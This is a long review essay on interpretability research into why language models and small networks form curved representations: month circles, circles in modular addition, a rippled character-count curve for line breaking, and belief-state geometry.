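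This result depends heavily on its assumptions. Ordinary addition obeys the same two rules, and its natural shape is an infinite straight line. The requirement that the curve be compact rules out a line, and Hwang and Park assume it when they join 0 to p at the start. The task doesn't require a continuous curve either, since it involves only 113 separate numbers. The derivation therefore shows that if a network puts the numbers on a single smooth curve that respects the task, the curve must be a circle. To explain why a network would use such a simple curve, Hwang and Park rely on training's tendency toward small weights and few dimensions, which is part of the explanation they set out to replace.

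### Changing the task changes the shape

The best evidence that the task causes these circles comes from changing the task. Gromov considered tasks of the form f(a) + g(b), for any functions f and g, and found that the waves follow f(a) and g(b) instead of a and b. For example, if the task is a² + b² modulo 97, the numbers 3 and 94 have the same square, so the predicted weights treat them identically, even though they are at different points on the circle for ordinary modular addition. The inputs are the same in both tasks, and only the correct answers differ. Gromov concluded that the features have a "structure [that] is determined by the task".

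Modular multiplication also becomes rotation if you reorder the nonzero numbers around the circle. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. If you arrange the numbers in that order, multiplying by 3 moves each one forward by one place. Hwang and Park predict this kind of reordered circle for modular multiplication, and they report roughly circular embeddings across their modular tasks.

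They also trained networks on tasks without a cycle, such as predicting the distance between two points in a graph or determining which of two people is older, taller or heavier. The embeddings took on the structure of the task, such as a grid for points on a lattice. Small transformers therefore do not always form circles when they grok.

Classifiers don't produce circles by default either. The theory of neural collapse predicts that a trained classifier will spread its classes as evenly as possible, which for p classes takes p − 1 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts this with the two-dimensional circles reported in many studies of modular addition. It also notes that the weights that produce the answers typically become organised before the embeddings do. This order makes sense if the pressure to form a circle comes from the answers and works backwards to the inputs.

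### Does the task need a circle?

All this is good evidence that modular addition can cause circles. Claiming that the task requires them goes much further, and Zhong and colleagues' results count against that claim.

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and compared ordinary attention with a version that always gives both inputs the same weight. Both versions learned circular embeddings. The version with ordinary attention appeared to use the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The equal-weight version used what they call the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two inputs' points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates.

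For March plus two months, the two angles are 90 and 60 degrees. Their midpoint lies at 75 degrees, and doubling that gives 150 degrees, which is May. For November plus four months, the angles are 330 and 120 degrees. Their midpoint lies at 45 degrees, and doubling that gives 90 degrees, which is March. But the method fails for November plus five months. The points at 330 and 150 degrees are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction.

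No two of 59 evenly spaced points on a circle are exactly opposite, but many pairs nearly are, and the Pizza network compensates by using several circles. It got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network got every sum right with three circles.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They examined hundreds of trained networks, along with the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both types, the first hidden layer arranged the pairs of numbers in the same filled disc, which is the shape you get by adding two points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". But they also found that networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, form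 a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. So even if they are right about the Clock, circular embeddings don't determine what the next layer does with them.

Many networks learn modular addition without circles, which is a more serious problem for the claim that the task requires them. Zhong and colleagues found networks with perfect accuracy on unseen pairs whose embeddings formed lines or complicated three-dimensional curves. By their measure, only 34% of one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of transformers with two to four layers. The measure is strict, since it requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave, and some of the rejected shapes may still be periodic. They left the non-circular algorithms for later study. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that a network needs a clean circle to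 do modular addition.

The most efficient shape also depends on the network's components. Gromov's neurons square their totals, whereas the transformers that Nanda, Zhong and their colleagues trained use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that the input weights of a trained ReLU network look more like square waves, which jump between two values, than like smooth cosines. In networks built by hand, square waves were more accurate with ReLU and cosines were more accurate with squaring. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that cosine weights can also work with ReLU, giving the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. This proof does not show that training will produce cosine weights.

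Some circles in these networks contribute very little to the output. The sixth frequency in Nanda and colleagues' embeddings has no significant role in the later layers. In Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, the three main circles gave 99.7% accuracy without the three extra ones, which gave only 16.7% by themselves. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles formed early in training to handle nearly opposite pairs and later became redundant. If so, a task can cause a circle to form even if the finished network hardly uses it.

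### Addition does not fix the order

Modular addition also does not determine which numbers are neighbours on the circle. Doubling every number turns 3 + 4 = 7 into 6 + 8 = 14, which is still correct. With a modulus of 113, 12,656 ways of relabelling the numbers keep every sum correct. A circle's frequency rearranges the numbers in the same way. At frequency 14, the neighbours of 50 are 42 and 58, and none of the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network puts the numbers in counting order.

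Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, tested what happens when a second task removes this freedom. They trained one transformer on two separate sets of tokens for the same 113 numbers. With addition alone, the internal vectors for the same answer in the two sets were unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.015. The second task was to output the larger of the two numbers. This task has no cyclic symmetry, and only one labelling of the numbers satisfies both tasks. When it was added, the similarity rose to 0.843.

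The task without a cycle did not stop the networks from using waves to add. In every network that Riemenschneider and Frank analysed, removing the five strongest frequencies cut accuracy on addition by at least 96 percentage points. The task did make training less reliable, and they needed 72 runs to get 20 networks that reached 98% accuracy on everything. They applied the frequency test only to addition, so the results don't show whether the networks also learned a straight line for comparing sizes.

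The months have the same ambiguity. Suppose each month is a turn of 150 degrees instead of 30. November is then at 210 degrees, and adding five months turns it another 30 degrees to 240, where April is. Addition works just as well on this circle, but January's neighbours are June and August. Language models put January between December and February. Co-occurrence counts predict that order, whereas the need to add months is compatible with either. Another task, such as judging whether a date falls in winter, might favour the calendar order, but then that task would have to explain it, not modular addition.

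## The case from line-length tracking: a curve for counting characters

Unlike the circles for modular addition, the curve for character counts comes from a large language model trained on ordinary text, and it represents a quantity that isn't written in any token. Gurnee and colleagues, who first published their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2025, traced how the model builds this curve and uses it to determine where a line should end. They argue that the curve bends because a straight line would work badly.

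### Breaking lines at a fixed width

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have a maximum number of characters per line. To predict such text well, a model has to predict where each line breaks. This is hard because the model receives the text as a list of integers, without the letters or the page layout. It has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long the earlier lines were, and whether the next word fits.

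In one of the test prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 after the words "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line first. If the next word were "tin", the model could continue on the same line.

For a systematic test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Each line broke at the last word boundary that fitted. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

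A linear probe can recover the character count from the residual stream almost perfectly, even though the average vectors for the 150 counts lie on a twisting curve in six dimensions. In a sparse dictionary of the model's features, ten features cover overlapping stretches of this curve. For example, one is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65. The stretches get longer as the count rises, so the model distinguishes large counts less finely than small ones.

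### From token lengths to a line break

The model starts from the lengths of individual tokens, which its embeddings already contain. If you average the embeddings of all tokens with the same number of characters, the averages for lengths 1 to 14 form a ring with an up-and-down wobble.

Attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a running count. Each head attends to the previous line break when it is close, and spreads its attention over recent tokens when the break is further away. One head, for instance, attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line, then switches to the preceding four to eight tokens. The share of attention on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains so far. The head multiplies that number by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects the result if the recent tokens were unusually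 long or short.

A single attention head's output varies along a nearly straight line. But the heads switch over at different distances from the line break, so their outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

Next, the model compares the count with the line width. Each line-break token stores the length of the line before it on a second curve, much like the first. An attention head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads" whose weights rotate one curve against the other so that, for example, a count of 45 lines up with a width of 50. Such a head attends to the line break when the current line is nearly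 full, whatever the width.

A single boundary head can give almost the same output with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model needs several to distinguish all the relevant distances. It has sets of about three, each head with a different offset. Their combined output lies on a curve that represents the number of characters remaining, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variation.

The last step is to check whether the next word fits on the line. Late in the network, the vectors for characters remaining are nearly perpendicular to those for the length of the next word. Adding one of each puts every combination of the two numbers at its own point on a rough grid, where a linear boundary separates the combinations in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. On real text, this boundary gave an actual line break a higher score than another token 91% of the time.

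### Interventions on the count

Gurnee and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model depends on the count curve. In the first, they deleted the subspace containing the curve from one early layer. The model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also deleted a random subspace of the same size.

Second, they changed the model's internal count without changing the text. In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for a different one. Doing this within the six-dimensional subspace containing the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

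They also misled the model by changing only the text. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, these heads split their attention between it and the real line break, and the model became much less likely to predict a new line. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones were mainly code symbols.

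This is strong evidence that Haiku uses the count and reads it from these six dimensions, but weaker evidence about the curvature. Deleting the subspace would remove the count whatever shape the representation had, and swapping one average vector for another would also work if the averages lay on a straight line.

### Why a straight line might not be enough

The argument for curvature is instead about capacity. If the model placed the 150 counts at equal intervals along a straight line, the intervals would have to be large enough to stand out from noise, so the vectors for the highest counts would be very long. Transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer uses it, which leaves mainly differences in direction. A straight line covers at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so neighbouring counts would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average.

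The model could instead give each character count its own dimension, but that would take 150 dimensions to represent one quantity. The representation of 42 would also be no more similar to that of 43 than to that of 142, so a small counting error would do as much harm as a large one.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions can be long without moving far from the origin, so neighbouring counts can be similar and still far enough apart to distinguish. Gurnee and colleagues describe the rippled curve as the optimal trade-off between using few dimensions and keeping counts distinguishable.

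Their other argument concerns the boundary heads. If the count and the width were each stored as a single number, a dot product could only multiply them. A count of 45 would then score higher against a width of 100 than against a width of 50, although the line is much closer to its end when the width is 50.

On a circle, the dot product depends on the angle between two points instead. Suppose each character is a turn of 2 degrees and a head shifts the count forward by five characters. For a width of 50, a count of 45 then scores cos 0° = 1, and a count of 30 scores cos 30° = 0.87. The score is highest at the right count, but the peak is very broad. Adding waves that turn two and three times as fast, with equal weight on all three, lowers the score for a count of 30 to 0.46. These faster waves are the ripples, and each takes up two more dimensions.

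Curvature helps a head that finds the end of a line with a dot product. But the model could compare the character count with the line width in other ways. For example, an attention head could copy the line width to the current token, and a later layer could subtract the count from it. Haiku does something similar in its last step, where it compares two quantities that lie on only moderately curved lines. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that less curvature is enough there because the numbers are small. That fits the capacity argument, but it also means that a model can compare two quantities without a strongly curved representation.

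### Two sources of ripples

To explain the ripples, Gurnee and colleagues begin with an idealised circle of points in which each point is similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. This is easy to arrange with 150 points in 150 dimensions. They then keep only the five dimensions that best preserve the similarities. As a result, the similarity between two points falls below zero and then rises above it again for points farther apart on the circle. This rebound is called ringing, a term from signal processing.

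You can see where it comes from if similarity falls off very steeply with distance. The five dimensions then hold a constant, a wave that goes round once and a wave that goes round twice, all with nearly equal weight. For two points separated by an angle θ, the similarity is approximately

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5.

The similarity between two points on the circle falls from 1 when they coincide to 0 when they are 72 degrees apart and −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 when they are on opposite sides. In Haiku, the probes, the dictionary features and the average vectors for the counts all show this pattern.

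Gurnee and colleagues also built a simple physical model of 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions, joined in a ring so that the curve has no endpoints. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side and repels all the others. The points settle into a rippled curve, and their similarities show ringing. The curve bends more if you add dimensions or let each point attract fewer neighbours. In three dimensions it resembles the seam of a baseball.

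The simulation, which contains no text and no task, shows that ripples form when many points have to share a few dimensions while resembling only their neighbours, but not why they resemble their neighbours. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model has to distinguish even adjacent counts, but its estimates of the count are noisy, and completely unrelated vectors would not be robust to that noise. Karkada and colleagues' theory is that nearby words occur together in text, and the ripples are the higher harmonics of that pattern.

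The mathematics is otherwise almost the same. In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues derive ringing from the eigenvectors of a circulant table of similarities, the same kind of table used to explain why the months lie on a circle. The similarities in their table are the ones the model needs, while those in the table for the months come from word counts.

The appendix also describes a limitation of the physical model. A boundary head needs a linear operation that slides the count curve along itself, moving each count to the position of a slightly larger one. Curves made of waves allow this, but curves produced by attraction and repulsion generally don't. Haiku's curve does allow it, and is close to a sum of waves. Waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice. Crowding alone explains why the curve has ripples,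 but not why the boundary heads can rotate it in this way.

### Ripples from smoothness alone

A more sceptical explanation, which requires neither a task nor co-occurrence, is that principal components often look like waves even when the underlying data don't oscillate. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these "phantom oscillations", a term from a 2023 paper by Shinn. They can arise whenever data vary smoothly over time or space. Each component has its own frequency, and the slower ones explain more of the variance.

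Shinn's warning was about data analysis in general. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss what it means for neuroscience, where researchers often look for simple patterns in large recordings. The same problem affects neural networks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that even a random walk produces looping curves when you plot its principal components against each other, and recommends looking for independent evidence before interpreting the turns.

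Curved plots are common. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports them for many smoothly varying quantities, such as temperature, and links them to symmetries in the data. Gurnee and colleagues also found the baseball-seam shape for the row and column numbers of tables.

The sceptical explanation fits the plots of the count curve well. The average vectors change gradually from 1 to 150 characters, so wavy principal components would be unsurprising even if the model didn't use them. The explanation fits the ringing less well. In a long random walk with the average position subtracted, the dot product between two points falls steadily with the distance between them and changes sign at most once in each direction, but Haiku's similarities become positive again further out. That suggests real compression into a few dimensions, although a model could compress text statistics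 in the same way as a quantity required for a task.

### A count is not a word

The origin of the count is harder to explain on the input-statistics view. The count has no row in the co-occurrence table, so Haiku has to compute it on each line. Its early layers also refine the result. From one layer to the next, the similarity between neighbouring counts becomes more sharply peaked and the ringing gets stronger. Training rewards a model only for better predictions, so it is hard to see why many heads would jointly produce and sharpen this count unless it helped later layers.

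*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (Chaudhari, 2026) gives some evidence about when the curve forms, from a small transformer trained to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a single fixed width. The curve of character counts formed during an abrupt transition, as the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Deleting the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve approached its final shape. Starting with smaller random weights delayed the transition.

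Here the geometry and its use developed together, whereas Karkada and colleagues propose that for words, simple statistics produce the geometry first and circuits then build on it. But the model couldn't have predicted line breaks accurately without some form of count, so this timing was to be expected whatever shape the count took. Also, because the width was fixed, the model never had to compare its count with a range of widths, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about rotation.

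A second language model uses the same geometry for other kinds of counting. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. They found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. The same heads are active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and text-table cells, and while the model processes haikus.

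Dunefsky and colleagues examined the mechanism with strings of random characters, whose content doesn't indicate where they end, so the model has to count. After two strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will end at the same length. The researchers took the vectors at the closing marks of two shorter strings and inserted them at the closing marks of two longer ones. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length.

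The heads store the target length on one curve and the current position on another. For two of the three heads, the curves line up best when the position equals the target, and the third responds somewhat earlier. The similarities show ringing here too. Models from two different companies use similar geometry to compare a running count with a target. The task-demand view predicts this more directly than the word co-occurrence view does.

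### The curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated part of the Haiku study with open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks. They also fitted linear probes at each layer and computed the principal components at the layer where the probe worked best.

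| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 79% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 94% |

GPT-2 is bad at the task and has a weak, untidy curve, while the stronger models have smooth ones. Size alone doesn't explain this, since even the largest GPT-2 does much worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the difference comes from the training data. If so, the result is compatible with both views, because a model trained on little wrapped text has little exposure to the statistical pattern and little need to count characters.

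A probe reads the character count about equally well from both Pythia models, but the smaller model predicts little more than half as many line breaks as the larger one. A model can therefore represent the count clearly without using it well to predict line breaks.

The open models also have simpler curves than Haiku. Three dimensions are usually enough to describe them, and the fourth to sixth components, where Haiku's curve has a further twist, are less consistent. In the first two components of the stronger models, the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters. The test used 150-character lines, so the period could reflect the range of counts that Sinii and Balagansky chose to measure.

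Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, partly checked this in Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same single turn at up to 150 characters, but the curve did not make a second turn when they extended the range to 300. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variance in the shorter range but only 18% in the longer one. So in these models "helix" describes a curve that turns once as it rises, and doesn't imply a cycle that repeats every 155 characters.

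Todd and colleagues then tested how much the exact shape matters. They fine-tuned the model by pulling its internal vectors towards a chosen target shape, without training it on correct line breaks, and measured how many characters too early it broke lines.

| Target for the internal vectors | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Count read directly from one dimension | 7.9 |
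| Evenly spaced points on a straight line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |

The helix gives the best result, but training a single dimension to match the count is almost as good. This weakens the claim that curvature is essential but doesn't refute it, because the one-dimensional targets leave the other dimensions free, and the model's existing curvature may remain there. A decisive test would have to remove the curvature while preserving the count.

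The ideal helix is also an imperfect description of what the model uses. Deleting the three dimensions that define the helix had little effect at widths up to 150 characters, but deleting the three largest principal components of the count vectors raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters.

### An older helix in GPT-2

GPT-2 has a much cleaner curve for a different kind of position, a token's place in the input. It learns one vector for each of the 1,024 places and adds that vector to the token's embedding. Adam Yedidia plotted these vectors in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* and found a helix. In the small version of GPT-2, three of the 768 dimensions capture 90% of the variance. Of the nine GPT-2 models Yedidia examined, all but OpenAI's largest have a clear helix.

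Like a character count, a token position isn't a word, but GPT-2 doesn't have to compute it because each position has its own vector that training can move freely. Yedidia could not explain why training arranges these vectors in a helix. Commenters on the post suggested reasons much like those that Gurnee and colleagues later gave for Haiku. On a helix, looking back a fixed number of tokens can be the same rotation at every position, and a coiled curve can keep 1,024 positions apart without very long vectors. Both ideas are plausible, but nobody in that discussion tested them by changing how GPT-2 was trained.

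## Whether there are two kinds of curved feature, and what separates "statistics" from "task"

Months form a circle in word-embedding models that never add months, and numbers form circles in modular-addition networks whose inputs follow no cyclic pattern. Prieto and colleagues accept both results and argue that there are two kinds of curved feature with different causes. They trained small networks to demonstrate each kind. Their division relies on a clean separation between statistics and task, which is hard to draw for a language model because its task is to reproduce the statistics of its text.

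### How compression produces a circle

Prieto and colleagues start from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. In earlier toy models, features were rare and unrelated, so interference was only noise, and the networks kept the directions as far apart as possible. This doesn't explain why a network would arrange the months in an ordered circle. Prieto and colleagues point out that real features are correlated, and that interference between correlated features can be useful.

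They tested this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, one for each of the most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common words such as prepositions. A 1 means that the word occurs somewhere in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network adds up the vectors of the words that are present and reconstructs word i as

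ReLU(|w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i), summed over all j ≠ i.

Here w_i is the word's vector and f_i is 1 if the word is present. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is the interference. If the learned constant b_i is negative, the ReLU removes weak false signals.

With 1,000 dimensions, the first two principal components of the month vectors form a circle. The same analysis also gives a circle when applied directly to the twelve month columns of the data, without training a network. So the co-occurrence explanation also applies to this network, which only has to report which words it received.

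Interference can help the network reconstruct a word. For example, the vector for "Christmas" points in roughly the same direction as the one for "December", so when "December" is present, the network raises its estimate that "Christmas" is too. If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel out. Interference helps more with "Beatles", which the network can hardly reconstruct when it is the only word in the input. In 81% of the validation passages that contain "Beatles", the surrounding words improve its reconstruction.

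### When the circle disappears

The autoencoder's circle depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues showed this by training autoencoders of different dimensions on twelve artificial features with the same kind of cyclic correlation as the months. To generate each example, they chose a point on the cycle and switched features on at random, favouring those near that point.

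In the best purely linear solution with two dimensions, every month's vector has a squared length of 1/6, and the dot product of two months is 1/6 times the cosine of the angle between them. Leaving out the constants, April scores only 0.17 when it is present alone. When March and May are also present, April's score rises to 0.46 and October's falls to −0.46. The circle therefore reconstructs typical groups of months quite well, but single months poorly.

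The autoencoder with a ReLU also learns this circle when it has fewer than six dimensions. From six to ten dimensions, it represents the months in opposite pairs instead. Suppose January and July have vectors of length 1 pointing in opposite directions. When January is present, it scores 1 and July scores −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. This works unless both months are present, because their vectors then cancel. With twelve dimensions, each month gets its own dimension.

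The correlations in the data are the same in all these cases, so a cyclic pattern in the data is not enough to produce a circle. Something must also push the network to use less capacity.

Weight decay can favour the solution that exploits correlations even when there are more dimensions, because it penalises the total squared length of the feature vectors. In the solution that filters out interference, each feature needs a vector of length about 1, so the total is about equal to the number of features. In the solution that exploits correlations, the total equals the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are roughly 10,000 and 1,000.

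The WikiText autoencoders behaved as this argument predicts. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and had faded with 800, but they returned with 800 when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. That comparison covered clusters, not the months circle. In another comparison, the months lost their ordered arrangement at a smaller size than the first ten Roman numerals did, so a network can have room to separate one group of words while still compressing another.

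It is less clear how far this explanation applies to language models. The autoencoder has to store December and Christmas in the same compressed vector because it must reconstruct both. Prieto and colleagues also found a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list every word that had appeared so far, which also requires storing many words together. An ordinary language model predicts only the next token, so the argument applies only to the extent that the model keeps track of the other words in the passage.

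### Shapes without correlated inputs

Prieto and colleagues studied their second kind of feature using two tasks whose inputs are uncorrelated. One was addition modulo 113. In the other, the network received two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and had to say which of eight compass directions led from one to the other (Seattle, for example, is north-west of Denver). Each pair of numbers or cities appeared at most once, so no two inputs occurred together unusually often.

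The addition network still arranged its numbers on circles, and the city network learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. Subtracting coordinates is an easy way to find a direction, so a map is useful for this task.

Prieto and colleagues then tested whether the networks used these shapes. They kept only the part of the embeddings that held the sines and cosines, or the map coordinates, and replaced the rest with its average. They also ran the reverse test, replacing that part with its average and keeping the rest. The table gives the accuracy on test examples.

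| Task | Intact network | Only this part kept | This part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 94% | 3% |
| City directions | 98% | 93% | 22% |

In both tasks, the part kept was less than a tenth of the embedding dimensions. The figures show that the trained networks depend on the circles and the map, but the evidence about where these shapes come from is in the design of the data. The inputs were uncorrelated, so correlations between them can't explain the shapes.

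### Presence-coding and value-coding

Prieto and colleagues call the two kinds presence-coding and value-coding. A presence-coding feature indicates that a discrete item is present, such as the word "January", and a linear classifier can detect it. A value-coding feature encodes a real number, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, and a weighted sum of the vector's entries recovers that number.

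They explain the two kinds differently. Presence-coding features have no built-in arrangement, so any shape they form must come from correlations in the data and a shortage of dimensions. Value-coding features form a shape automatically. For example, if a network stores the sine and cosine of an angle, plotting one against the other gives a circle, however many dimensions the network has.

A circle usually satisfies both definitions. If twelve months lie around a circle, a linear classifier can pick out each one, and a weighted sum can recover the cosine of its angle. Even twelve perpendicular vectors pass the value-coding test, since a weighted sum can assign any number to each of them. The city experiment avoids this problem by testing the probe on cities it wasn't fitted to. But that shows only that the coordinates are there in a form that generalises, and a months circle built from co-occurrence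 could generalise too. The definitions describe what you can read from a representation, so they don't settle the disagreement, which is about why training produced it.

Another way to tell the two kinds apart is to test points between the known items, which should mean something only if the ring carries a continuous value. Besides testing clock times, Gupta and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B's weekday vector around the ring in equal steps. In an early layer, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Moving the vector partway towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for events such as a train's departure, but moving it in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

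This makes the weekdays look like presence-coding features, but it doesn't show that co-occurrence arranged them, because a task such as modular addition can also involve only discrete items.

### Comparing the shape with the data

Prieto and colleagues propose telling the two kinds apart by checking whether the features' arrangement matches how often they occur together in the data. The arrangement of the months matches, since neighbouring months co-occur more often than distant ones. The circles in modular addition and the city map don't match, because their inputs are uncorrelated.

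The test works well when the data have no relevant correlations, as in these experiments. It is much less informative for months in a language model, where a circle built for arithmetic could also follow calendar order and so match the counts.

A mismatch with co-occurrence statistics can also wrongly suggest that a feature comes from a task. Gemma has similar vectors for years a century apart, which doesn't match the co-occurrence counts, but the similarity reflects how the model processes digits, not a calculation that needs century-long steps. It isn't obvious what to compare for character counts, because a line position can't be both 42 and 43, so the two values never occur together at the same token. Features in the network that respond to both values overlap, but this overlap is part of what needs explaining. Prieto and colleagues leave the harder cases in real models to future work.

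### Pairs that carry no information

The test also depends on looking at features two at a time. In modular addition, this hides all of the structure.

Suppose a and b are independent and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1. Let c be the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For any given a, exactly one value of b produces each possible c, so c is also equally likely to be any of the p numbers. The probability of seeing a particular a together with a particular c is the probability of drawing that a and the one b that fits:

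P(a, c) = P(a) P(b = c − a) = 1/p × 1/p = P(a) P(c).

So a and c are independent. By the same argument, b and c are independent, and a and b were independent to begin with. In a co-occurrence table like the one Karkada and colleagues use, every entry would be 0. The table stays flat even if inputs and answers use the same tokens, because it is then the sum of three flat tables, one for each pair of positions. A real training set contains only a sample of the sums, so its counts vary randomly, with no cyclic pattern.

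The three numbers together are not independent. Each correct triple has probability 1/p², which is p times what independence would give (113 times when p = 113), and every incorrect triple has probability 0. Neither a nor b alone gives any information about c, but together they determine it.

So someone who favours the input-statistics view can reply that the circle does come from statistics, only from triples instead of pairs. The mathematics supports this. The table of triples, which has a 1 where c is the correct answer and a 0 elsewhere, is exactly

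(1/p) Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over k = 0, 1, …, p − 1.

Nanda and colleagues found these same cosine scores in their network's outputs. Waves describe this table as naturally as they describe the co-occurrence table for months. But every frequency has the same weight in this table, which is another way to see why addition doesn't favour counting order.

This reply keeps the word "statistics" but gives up much of what made the view distinctive. The triples include the correct answers, so they describe the task completely. If they count as data statistics, nothing a network could learn from its training data would be evidence against the view.

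The city task falls in between. The two input cities are independent of each other, but each is correlated with the answer. Seattle is north-west of most other US cities and Miami is south-east of most, so counting how often each city goes with each answer would already give a rough map. Prieto and colleagues are right that correlations between the inputs can't explain this map, but pairwise statistics that include the answers might. Modular addition separates task from statistics more cleanly.

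### When the task is prediction

For a language model, the line between statistics and task is even harder to draw. Training rewards the model for giving the next token a high probability, and the model scores best when its probabilities match those in the data, so its task is to fit a distribution. Haiku has to count characters only because some of its training text has lines of a fixed width, which is a statistical fact about that text. A model also has to add months only because people write sentences in which the answer follows from a month and a number.

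The influence also runs in the other direction. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) argues that a model that predicts the next token accurately also arranges its token embeddings by the contexts in which each token appears, although it is never trained to predict those contexts. The paper adds that this depends on the network's output stage. A simple output stage, which scores tokens by dot products, can't capture much of the complexity, so the representations must contain more of the structure.

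Whether a language model's curved features come from statistics or from the task is therefore a poor question if "statistics" means everything in the data. A narrower question is whether simple statistics, such as how often two words appear near each other, are enough to produce the curve, or whether it forms only when the network has to combine several inputs to get an answer. The word-embedding results are a clear example of the first case, and the modular-addition results are a clear example of the second.

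### Predictive geometry

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) derive the shape from what a model must track to predict. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, they studied artificial sequences produced by processes with known hidden states.

One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Suppose you start reading at an unknown point. If you see 0 and then 1, the next bit must be the random one. If you see 1 and then 0, either the 0 was the random bit and the next bit is 0, or the 1 was the random bit and the next bit is 1. After either pair, the next bit has a 50% chance of being 1, but the sequences that can follow are different.

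Shai and colleagues use "belief state" to mean the probabilities an observer assigns to the hidden states of the process generating the data. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and these points can form an intricate pattern. They predicted this pattern from the process alone, trained a transformer only to predict the next token, and used linear regression to look for the pattern in its residual stream. For one process, the predicted pattern was a fractal, and they found it in a plane of the 64-dimensional residual stream. Because the regression was fitted to the predicted pattern, they also tried assigning the belief states to the wrong inputs, and the pattern collapsed to a point.

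A second process uses addition modulo 2. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. No two tokens in these sequences are correlated. The transformer still represented the 36 possible belief states, although Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from all layers to see the pattern. The distances between its representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between next-token predictions. So a network trained only on prediction can acquire a geometry that isn't present in pairwise token counts.

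This account is a compromise between the two views. The predicted geometry depends only on the distribution of the data, as the input-statistics view holds. But the geometry reflects relationships among any number of tokens and keeps only the distinctions that matter for predicting what comes next, which is a functional requirement.

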